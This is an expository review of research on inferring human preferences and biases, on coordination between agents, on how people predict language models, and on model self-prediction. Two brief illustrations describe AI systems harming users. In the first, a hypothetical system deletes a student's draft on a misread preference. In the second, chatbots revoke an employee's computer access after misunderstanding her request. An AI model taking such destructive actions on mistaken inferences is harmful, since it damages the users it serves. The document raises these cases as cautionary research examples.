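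Allowing for human bias helps a system only if it assumes the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributes her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

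People who know their own weaknesses are even harder to model. Someone who can't resist cakes may take a longer way home to avoid the bakery, and a modeller that doesn't account for temptation would wrongly conclude that they dislike bakeries.

A modeller can also learn from people's mistakes if it understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. A modeller that knows about the optimism therefore learns more from this person than from the rational one.

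### Preferences that no amount of watching reveals

Even when people are as rational as the modeller assumes, their choices don't fully reveal their preferences, beliefs and patience. Rawat and Rust (2026) illustrate this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that infer preferences from sequences of actions. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, a general model of someone's preferences, beliefs and patience has 321 unknown numbers, but the person's choice probabilities provide only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

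The explanation that people simply like doing whatever they do always fits their behaviour perfectly. Suppose a driver turns towards the bridge on 90% of mornings and takes the other road on 10%. If the turn towards the bridge has a value of log 0.9, the other turn has a value of log 0.1, and arriving anywhere has a value of zero, then the choice rule with β = 1 reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. But it also predicts that the driver will still turn towards the bridge on 90% of mornings after the bridge has closed.

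Observing people in different circumstances can rule out such explanations. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a person's preferences, apart from a constant, if the other assumptions are correct. Knowing people's goals also helps. Researchers could estimate what professional tennis players believe about where to serve because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win.

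Systems can work well in practice despite this ambiguity. Google Maps researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved recommended routes by 16–24% on the measure they used. Perhaps this worked well because the new journeys were much like the old ones, so the model could recommend good routes with little information about why people preferred them.

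Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much worse when the modeller doesn't know how rational the target is. They split behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (the process that turns wants into actions, mistakes included). Many combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. A woman who always takes the stairs may want exercise and plan well, hate exercise and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and take the stairs mechanically.

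Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces what the person did. Observing the person more can't help, because the proof already assumes that the modeller knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. The perverse explanation differs from the sensible one by only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple. The mechanical explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it contains the behaviour and almost nothing else.

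A realistic account of someone's wants and biases has to contain much more, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. They argue for this last step but don't prove it, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic account.

Their result limits what a modeller can know about a person's wants, not how well it can predict her actions. All three explanations of the woman's behaviour predict that she will take the stairs. The difference between them matters for a system that is supposed to help her, because it affects whether installing a lift would help.

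People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. Similarity might supply these assumptions where data about behaviour can't. For example, someone who has regretted eating cake has a reason to think that another person eating cake is making a mistake. But a designer could program the same assumption into a machine that has had no such experience.

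### How wrong can the assumption be?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be and still support correct inferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a modeller using the noisy choice rule can have the wrong value of β and still rank all of a person's possible plans correctly. This agrees with the earlier example, in which the modeller knew which option the woman preferred but not how strongly. If the rule is wrong in any other way, a correct full ranking is not guaranteed.

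The guarantee also requires the person to have the same β in every situation. Suppose a man chooses lunch in a hurry, with β = 1, and holidays at leisure, with β = 5. A better lunch is worth 2 units to him and a better holiday is worth 1. His choices reveal only β multiplied by value, which is 2 for lunch and 5 for the holiday, so a modeller who assumes a single β will think the holiday matters more to him.

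A modeller that only needs to identify the best plan, not rank the others, can tolerate more error in its assumptions about how the person chooses. It can still find the best plan if, in every situation, the person is most likely to take the best action and has some chance of taking each of the others. The impatient student doesn't meet this condition, because the film is his most likely choice but not his best one. If the modeller assumes perfect rationality instead of the noisy rule, any such error can mislead it.

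Misjudging a person's patience is a particular problem. If the modeller is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, none of the standard models can guarantee even the best plan. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small this error is, the inferred preferences can be nearly unrelated to the true ones. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a small error would presumably do little harm.

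For example, suppose a modeller believes that a woman discounts money by 1% a month, when the true rate is 2%. If she receives a $1 million loan on arriving somewhere and repays $1.01 million a month later, the modeller calculates that the loan has no net value to her. It could therefore add such loans to its account of what she values without changing any choice it predicts. At her true rate, each loan is worth about $9,800 to her, which would outweigh most ordinary preferences.

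This is a worst case, and few people's preferences contain anything like the hidden million-dollar loan. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a modeller may avoid the problem by considering a narrower range of preferences, provided the range still includes the true ones. They also don't settle whether the result holds for the student's kind of impatience, which doesn't discount each further delay at the same rate. Their proofs show that good inferences aren't guaranteed, but don't establish how often bad ones occur.

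### Learning how people choose

A system could learn how an agent makes choices instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some agents were perfectly rational, while others were impatient, short-sighted or wrong about risks, and half chose partly at random. The system inferred what each agent wanted, and the researchers measured what percentage of the maximum reward it would collect for the agent by acting on that inference.

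| Simulated agent | System assumes perfect rationality | System assumes noisy rationality | System learns the planner from known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and impatient | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% |

Impatience alone did little harm to the system that assumed perfect rationality, probably because impatient agents often reached the best reward in the end. Random mistakes harmed it severely, because it had to treat each one as deliberate.

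The system in the last column was first given 7,000 tasks along with the agent's goals, so it could learn how the agent planned. Another version was not given any goals but started from the assumption that agents were close to rational, and it averaged 86%. Without that assumption it collected 3% or less, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

With rational agents, an exact planner that correctly assumed they were rational reached 98%. The learned planners reached only about 87%, because a neural network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues used no human data. People may also have different biases in different tasks, in which case what a system learned from one task would mislead it in the next.

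Recent research applies the same idea to language models. Developers commonly train these models on human feedback, in which people compare two answers and say which is better. The standard method turns these comparisons into scores using the noisy choice rule, with one β for everybody. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β instead. A second language model estimates how likely each preference is to reflect a known bias, and a higher likelihood lowers β, so the preference counts for less.

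In one experiment, a model was trained on comparisons in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer to 42% of the test questions. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 2%. Every fixed value tested did about equally badly, as the mathematics of β suggests, because a different constant changes the strength of the inferred preferences but not their direction. Training with a variable β instead raised the share of unbiased answers to 68%.

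The biased comparisons were simulated, so the result may not carry over to real annotators. The method also relies on the judge recognising biases. For the four types of bias that the judge could barely detect, accuracy improved by one percentage point or less. By letting the judge decide which preferences are mistakes, Horter and colleagues in effect make the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. They acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic.

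Other researchers try to infer more about the person. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to estimate biases in what people pay attention to, so that a modeller can distinguish someone who ignored an obstacle from someone who didn't notice it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that people's behaviour stays fixed, since a newcomer's early choices may reflect ignorance rather than preference. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing the situations that would reveal most about how a person thinks. For the impatient student, asking about next month would reveal far more than watching another evening.

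These methods can model minds that differ from the modeller's, but each must start from some set of ways people might think. A bias outside that set will still look like a preference or noise.

### Partners trained with copies of themselves

When two agents act together, each has to predict the other to choose its own move. Developers often train agents for such tasks by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This can build in the assumption that a partner reasons the same way, without anyone specifying it, because during training the partner always does.

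Self-play produced superhuman chess programs, but *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* notes that agents trained this way do poorly with people, especially when they have to cooperate. Cooperation is harder because a partner who does something unexpected can ruin a plan that depended on them, whereas a chess opponent's mistakes usually make the game easier to win.

The standard demonstration is a 2019 study by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with people they did worse than agents trained alongside a model that imitated human play. The second group's advantage was smaller with real people than with the imitation model, but it supports the view that a machine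 can learn to work with people from data about them.

Poor play by humans can't be the whole explanation, because self-play agents can also fail with each other. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Agents trained together can develop a code in which a hint about colour means "play your newest card", while another pair may develop a different code that works just as well. When agents from separate training runs play together, each misreads the other's hints.

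Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. If two agents from separate training runs have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger could also distinguish from the rest.

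One remedy, "other-play", randomly relabels interchangeable things, such as levers or card colours, during training so that agents can't rely on conventions based on arbitrary labels. Agents trained this way scored higher in Hanabi with partners from separate training runs and, in preliminary tests, with people.

Agents from separate training runs can have the same design, training method and goal, which makes them more alike structurally than any two people. They still fail to coordinate because they lack a shared history. Structural similarity helps an agent predict a partner's choice when there is one best answer, but not when several answers are equally good and the choice depends on chance events in the partner's past.

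Partners who share a history may hardly need to model each other. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe research on cooperative counting in which players had to think about their partner to establish a strategy, but could then rely on it without further reflection as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. An agent trained only with copies of itself also has a strategy that works, but it has not practised finding one with a stranger.

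## How well do people predict AI systems, and what does each side expect of the other?

Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, but people have had only a few years to learn how language models behave. Developers also keep replacing the models, so what someone learns about one may not apply to the next. If familiarity matters more than similarity, AI systems should predict people better than people predict AI systems.

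People who know little about an agent tend to reason from what they know about people. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims that AI is nearing human-level intelligence, quotes psychologists who call such knowledge, especially self-knowledge, a "readily accessible base" for judging unknown agents. People apply this knowledge to machines too, which should work only to the extent that machines respond as people do.

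### Guessing what a machine can do

Someone who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones too. People tend to expect the same of language models, but the models' successes and failures often don't follow this pattern.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 judgements covered 79 kinds of task, including arithmetic, law and moral reasoning. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that probably would. According to a statistical model fitted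 to the judgements, people were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

The researchers used this statistical model to estimate what people would expect of eight real language models, and compared the estimates with the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might where mistakes do serious harm, GPT-4 came last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

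The evidence for GPT-4's last place is weak, because it scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be that the model will correctly answer questions it gets wrong. This confidence was a little over 60% for all eight models. People would therefore have anticipated every model's mistakes poorly, and GPT-4's only slightly worse than the others'.

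Such errors can make a stronger system less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who uses the first system only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If they assume that the second can do all three and use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

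People can also underestimate a system. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary of *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assume that what is difficult for humans is difficult for AI. They may therefore stop using a good system because it failed at something they find easy.

These expectations are hard to correct. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small change in the wording or format of a question can make a system fail where it would otherwise succeed, and that users can't see in advance where a system is unreliable. They therefore can't judge from its average performance whether to trust it with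 a particular task.

### Predicting what a machine will choose

Many decisions have no right answer, so predicting them requires some sense of the system's preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants didn't know this. The table shows average answers to three of the problems. In the last, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

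| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens out of 100 to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction lay between people's own average choice and GPT-4o's, but at most about a fifth of the way to GPT-4o's. In the ninth, the bet shown above, people expected GPT-4o to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was much more cautious.

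Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. For each extra token a participant gave the stranger, they predicted that GPT-4o would give about a third of a token more. All of them were predicting the same number, so these differences reflect the participants and not GPT-4o. By Dawes's argument, consulting your own choice is reasonable if you believe the target chooses much as people do, so the participants' main mistake was believing this of GPT-4o.

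He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices. These people projected slightly more than the earlier participants had when predicting GPT-4o, but were far more accurate. On average, they overestimated what others would give the stranger by 4 tokens, whereas the earlier participants had underestimated what GPT-4o would give by 17. Projection led to more accurate predictions when the target resembled the predictor. People also know a great deal about other people, which may have helped. The figures for GPT-4o come from answers it gave without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently.

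### Do experience and explanations help?

Participants who used AI more often predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than the others, and projected about as much. One reason may be that people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely find out what it would have advised in other cases, or which of its answers were wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that misjudgements of AI can survive repeated use. It describes research from 2015 in which people who watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they saw it do better than a human forecaster.

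Telling people where a system fails is more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled reviews, birds or satellite images with an AI system's help, and some read descriptions of the cases it tended to get wrong. The descriptions improved performance on reviews and birds but not on satellite images. Participants without descriptions also noticed some of these patterns, so people can learn about a system from experience when its failures are regular and visible.

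General explanations are less certain to help people predict a system. Kandul (2023) distinguishes understanding how a system works from predicting what it will do. Someone who understands a system may still be unable to predict it, and its past accuracy can be enough to predict its performance.

Explanations of individual answers do not necessarily reveal mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI system's recommendation with an explanation, but could not ask it questions. People with AI advice did better overall, but worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

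### Sounding human

Language models sound like the people whose writing they learned from, but this reveals little about how they reach their answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven differences between human and machine judgement, such as that machines rely more on correlations than on causes, and argues that fluent, confident writing hides these differences. A system can therefore seem more similar to its users without becoming more similar.

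*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people became worse at spotting chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. The paper suggests that fluency also strengthens the impression of talking to a person. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite similar findings that people consider a robot more human if it uses human speech patterns, and more intelligent if it looks human.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a survey in which most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more. Using ChatGPT may have caused the belief, or people who already held it may have used ChatGPT more.

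Human-likeness can also reduce trust in a system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to Marginal Revolution, users drew strong conclusions from answers that were less similar, in human terms, to the ones they expected, even though these answers were no more informative about the system than others. As a result, they trusted and used it less.

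### Teaching people or changing the machine

Van der Meulen and colleagues' first solution is for people to learn how a particular system works. This requires developers to explain the system and the system to make its intentions clear. The research on descriptions of failures suggests that such teaching can work, but a lesson about one system may become obsolete when the developer updates that system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning "an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy" in their paper's title.

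Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should work out what a user understands about it and adapt its explanations accordingly. For example, a chess program could teach a concept unknown to human players by setting puzzles just beyond a player's current ability. They acknowledge that this requires a cooperative model, so it is unsuitable for checking whether a model is deceiving people. The approach could also leave out important aspects of the model's behaviour.

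The second solution is to build systems that work as people do, so that people can rely on what they already know. This idea is appealing because people predicted each other's choices accurately. But van der Meulen and colleagues point out that building such systems requires a thorough understanding of the human brain, and they warn developers against merely making a system *seem* human.

He and colleagues show mathematically that making a system's choices more human-like can leave its users worse off. Suppose a woman can accept a default choice or let an AI system choose. Her loss is the square of the gap between the choice made and the one she would have wanted, and it averages 1 unit with the default and 30 with the system. She thinks the system's gap is only a fifth of its true size, so she expects a loss of 30/25, or 1.2, and keeps the default. Developers then improve the system until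 its average loss is 20. She now expects 0.8, lets the system choose, and loses 20 units on average instead of 1. A system that matched her preferences closely would benefit her, but this slight improvement leaves her worse off.

Teaching therefore looks like the better option for now, especially if it focuses on where a system fails. It does not require the system to resemble anyone, and it corrects the overestimate of similarity that causes the woman's loss.

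### When each side models the other

When two agents interact, each one's model of the other may include the other's model of it, which researchers call mutual theory of mind. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant for "the usual report", the assistant has to consider both what she wants and what she believes it remembers in order to respond well.

*Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) uses a short story to show how people and chatbots can misunderstand each other. An employee asks her company's personnel chatbot for help with "FML", a business programme. She thinks she is dealing with a single service, but several bots pass her along, each with incomplete information about her. They conclude that she wants to take leave, so they approve it and cut off her access to the company's computers.

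Real systems also have trouble anticipating what a user expects. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested how well six language models could predict what users wanted from an answer. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average. Even when allowed many more guesses than that, the best model anticipated only about 40% of the expectations. The models predicted preferences about organisation and presentation better than they predicted practical requirements. Models evidently don't learn enough from vast records of human behaviour to predict what a particular person needs.

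### Guessing two thirds of the average

A simple game shows how far players take this kind of reasoning. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way chooses 22, and the next step gives 15. After *k* steps the choice is

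50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>,

which approaches zero. If everyone chooses zero, nobody can gain by choosing anything else, so zero is the game's Nash equilibrium. But it is a poor choice against people who stop after a step or two. If the average is 30, the best number is 20. Good players reason one step further than their opponents, so they need to know how far their opponents will go.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students in Edinburgh played a number-choosing game for money in groups of three. They chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4% against students and 15% against the AI systems. Of the 11 who chose zero against the AI systems, six said they expected the systems to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate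 by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

The students always played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. Excluding the one session that began with the relevant game against people reduced the difference in averages to 4 points, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15). Students still chose zero about three times as often against the AI systems, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.07).

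Both AI systems had chosen 50. The students who chose zero were wrong about their opponents but still beat them, because with choices of 0, 50 and 50, two thirds of the average is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Winning is therefore weak evidence that a player has modelled the other side correctly.

The participants recruited by He and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They predicted that GPT-4o would choose 49 on average, close to their own average of 51, but it chose 24. The two studies used different AI systems and different kinds of participants, since Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited mainly students of quantitative subjects. Those students' expectations would have fit GPT-4o better than the older systems they faced.

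Those expectations also fit much of the wider evidence. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. Exceptions included a study in which GPT-4 and other models did poorly in games that require coordination.

Kyung-Hoon Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told 28 language models that their opponents in this game were people, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times against each kind of opponent. Twenty-one models chose clearly lower numbers against AI models than against people. Among these 21, the median choice was 20 against people and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent, and twelve typically chose 0 against any AI model.

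GPT-3.5 typically chose 50 whoever the opponent was. Most of the newer models adjusted to their opponents, which they could not have done by only projecting their own reasoning. A choice of 20 against people implies an expected average of 30. The Edinburgh students chose about that, but He and colleagues observed an average of 51, for which the best choice would have been 34. In a game with members of the public, these models might therefore overestimate how far their opponents reason, much as other models overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles.

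Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AI models. The evidence is weak. A model could choose zero because it has read that computers are rational, without considering its own reasoning. Only eight of the 21 models had a lower median against models "like you" than against other AI models, and the average difference was about one point. Kim also classified a model that always chose zero as lacking self-awareness, because it treated all opponents alike.

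Deeper reasoning about a partner is not always useful. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe research on Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, in which the benefits diminished after three levels of such reasoning. They note that people sometimes struggle with the second level, and warn that a system that reasons too many levels deep may overestimate its human partner.

### Working together

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system is a better partner if it models the person it works with. In a version of Overcooked, 68 people made burgers with an agent that ran on a small language model, GPT-4o mini. Each participant worked with one agent that inferred their intentions from their actions and messages and one that did not. The researchers also varied whether the person, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

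The team did not perform significantly better when the agent modelled the person, but the modelling helped participants understand the agent and feel that it understood them. Teams did worst when both sides could send messages. Most participants found messages a burden in a timed game, and they learned more about the agent from its actions than from its messages.

Yin and colleagues conclude from this experiment that helping people to understand the agent was what mattered. But the participants' better understanding did not significantly improve performance either. The experiment also does not show that the agent's inferences were accurate. Participants tended to believe that the agent understood them when it coordinated its actions with theirs, but it might have done this without inferring their intentions correctly.

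Riedl and Weidmann provide larger and more recent evidence that a person's model of an AI system matters. They analysed 667 people's answers to questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. People working alone got 55.5% right. After adjusting for question difficulty, working with GPT-4o added 24 percentage points and working with Llama added 16, even though Llama alone got only 39% right.

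The researchers also scored people's messages for signs that they were considering what the AI knew. People with higher scores gained more from working with AI but did no better than others when working alone, so the scores weren't just measuring general ability. The AI's answers also improved when a person considered its perspective more than they usually did. This may be partly because such messages contain more of the information a model needs. The researchers also didn't train anyone to take the AI's perspective, so they can't be sure that doing so caused the improvement.

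Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that particular people worked unusually well with AI on particular questions, beyond what general skill and question difficulty would predict. They suggest this is because only the person was adapting, and they would expect more distinctive patterns if the AI had also adapted to each person.

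## Do language models predict similar models better?

Researchers struggle to separate the effects of similarity between people from the effects of other factors that come with it, because nobody can make two people who differ in only one respect. Developers can come close to this with language models. A model is a network of adjustable numbers that start at random values and change during training. If a developer trains the same design on the same data from two different random starting points, or "seeds", the two models will be about as alike as separately trained models can be. Researchers can compare such pairs with less similar pairs, such as two sizes of model from one company, and with pairs from different companies.

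Researchers can also control familiarity by training two models on the same record of a third model's behaviour. The right answers are clearer too, because researchers can run a model on the same question repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts. If the developer has released the model's weights, researchers can read the exact probability it gave to every possible next word.

In cross-prediction, one AI model predicts the outputs of another. Self-prediction is the limiting case of similarity, because the predictor and the target are the same model. If structural similarity helps, accuracy should rise gradually from unrelated models to close relatives to the model itself. If a model also has privileged self-access, meaning information about itself that no outside observer could get from its behaviour, accuracy should jump between its closest relative and the model itself.

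### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the word they would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they did little better than if they had always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of task.

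Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% with more training examples. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result.

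The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without giving it any information about how its answers had changed. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Its predictions therefore did not come only from facts about itself learned in the earlier training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the answer's second letter. This is simulation in the philosophers' sense, and the modeller's decision-making matches the target's exactly. Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The models did no better than always guessing the most common reply when predicting the length of their answer, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review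 of a film would be positive. A model produces a long answer one word at a time, so it probably can't work out the whole answer before giving its first word.

The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Training models to predict themselves also did not clearly help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

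Even where a model did predict itself better, the reason may be similarity rather than privileged self-access. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so each may have predicted itself better because it is more like itself than like the other. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need models that are nearly identical.

### From unrelated models to identical ones

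Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 freely available models, the largest of which had 270 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest. They sorted pairs of models into five grades, from most to least alike:

1. a model paired with itself
2. two models that differ only in their random seed
3. a basic model and a version with further training to follow instructions
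4. other models from the same family
5. unrelated models

They measured each model's grasp of English grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The direct measure reads the model's preference from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". They averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias towards one reply.

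They then tested how well each model's prompted answers predicted every model's direct preferences, including its own. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because easy pairs on which all models agree cannot reveal special knowledge. If models had privileged self-access, a model's answers should have predicted its own preferences better than they predicted the preferences of a model that differed only in its seed.

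The language models did not predict similar models better. All the correlations were weak, with none above 0.25. Pairs of unrelated models scored about 0.03 lower than a model paired with itself, and no other degree of similarity differed significantly from self-pairing.

Song and colleagues also measured similarity by correlating the direct preferences of A and B. A's answers predicted B's preferences better when the two models were more alike. The correlation across pairs was 0.32, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well A predicted B (0.32² ≈ 0.10). They attribute this trend largely to very dissimilar models. Among closely related models, greater similarity made little difference.

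A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, confirmed that models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. When the similarity of two models rose by 0.5, the correlation between A's answers and B's preferences rose by 0.05. If models had self-access, pairs of different models would have scored lower than a model paired with itself, after accounting for similarity. Instead, they scored 0.05 higher, whether the two models were from the same family or unrelated. This doesn't mean that models are worse at predicting themselves, because a model's similarity to itself is always 1, and if the benefit of similarity levels off among close relatives, a straight line will predict too high a score for a model paired with itself.

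In a second experiment, language models were asked which of two words better continued a text. The texts were encyclopedia entries, news articles, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and the results were much the same.

These experiments provide the most careful comparison of similar and dissimilar models, but they measure something closer to resemblance than to prediction. The researchers used model A's own judgments of some English sentences to predict model B's preferences, without asking A what B would prefer.

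*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge their own and each other's "temperature", a setting that determines how random a model's choice of words is. Four models each wrote sentences at high and low temperatures and judged which setting had produced them, then judged sentences by all four models. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models'. They seemed to judge by style, since they nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Accuracy across models was no better than chance, so the test could hardly have revealed an advantage for similar models.

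### Explaining another model

Evidence that similarity helps is stronger when models explain each other's internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained five models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. For a pattern that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely descriptions of new patterns matched reference descriptions, and for how well descriptions of Llama's complete activity at one point predicted when similar activity would occur.

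| Model giving the description | Match with reference | Complete activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |

Similarity explains such results at least as well as privileged self-access, the explanation Li and colleagues favor. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target itself. The 70B model did worse, though it is much larger and more capable.

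Part of the benefit of similarity probably comes from sharing an internal format. The researchers fed the target's activity directly into the model describing it, and models of different sizes or families encode information differently. The 70B model scored only 64 and 13 before the researchers trained a converter to translate the target's activity into the 70B model's format. Qwen had no converter, so its low scores may exaggerate how hard it is for an unrelated model to describe the target.

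People never receive another person's brain activity in this way, and models that interact normally see only text. A modeller that sees only behaviour may therefore gain much less from structural similarity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports, however, that researchers who build models to explain a target model usually start from a copy of it, because this tends to work better than starting from a different model.

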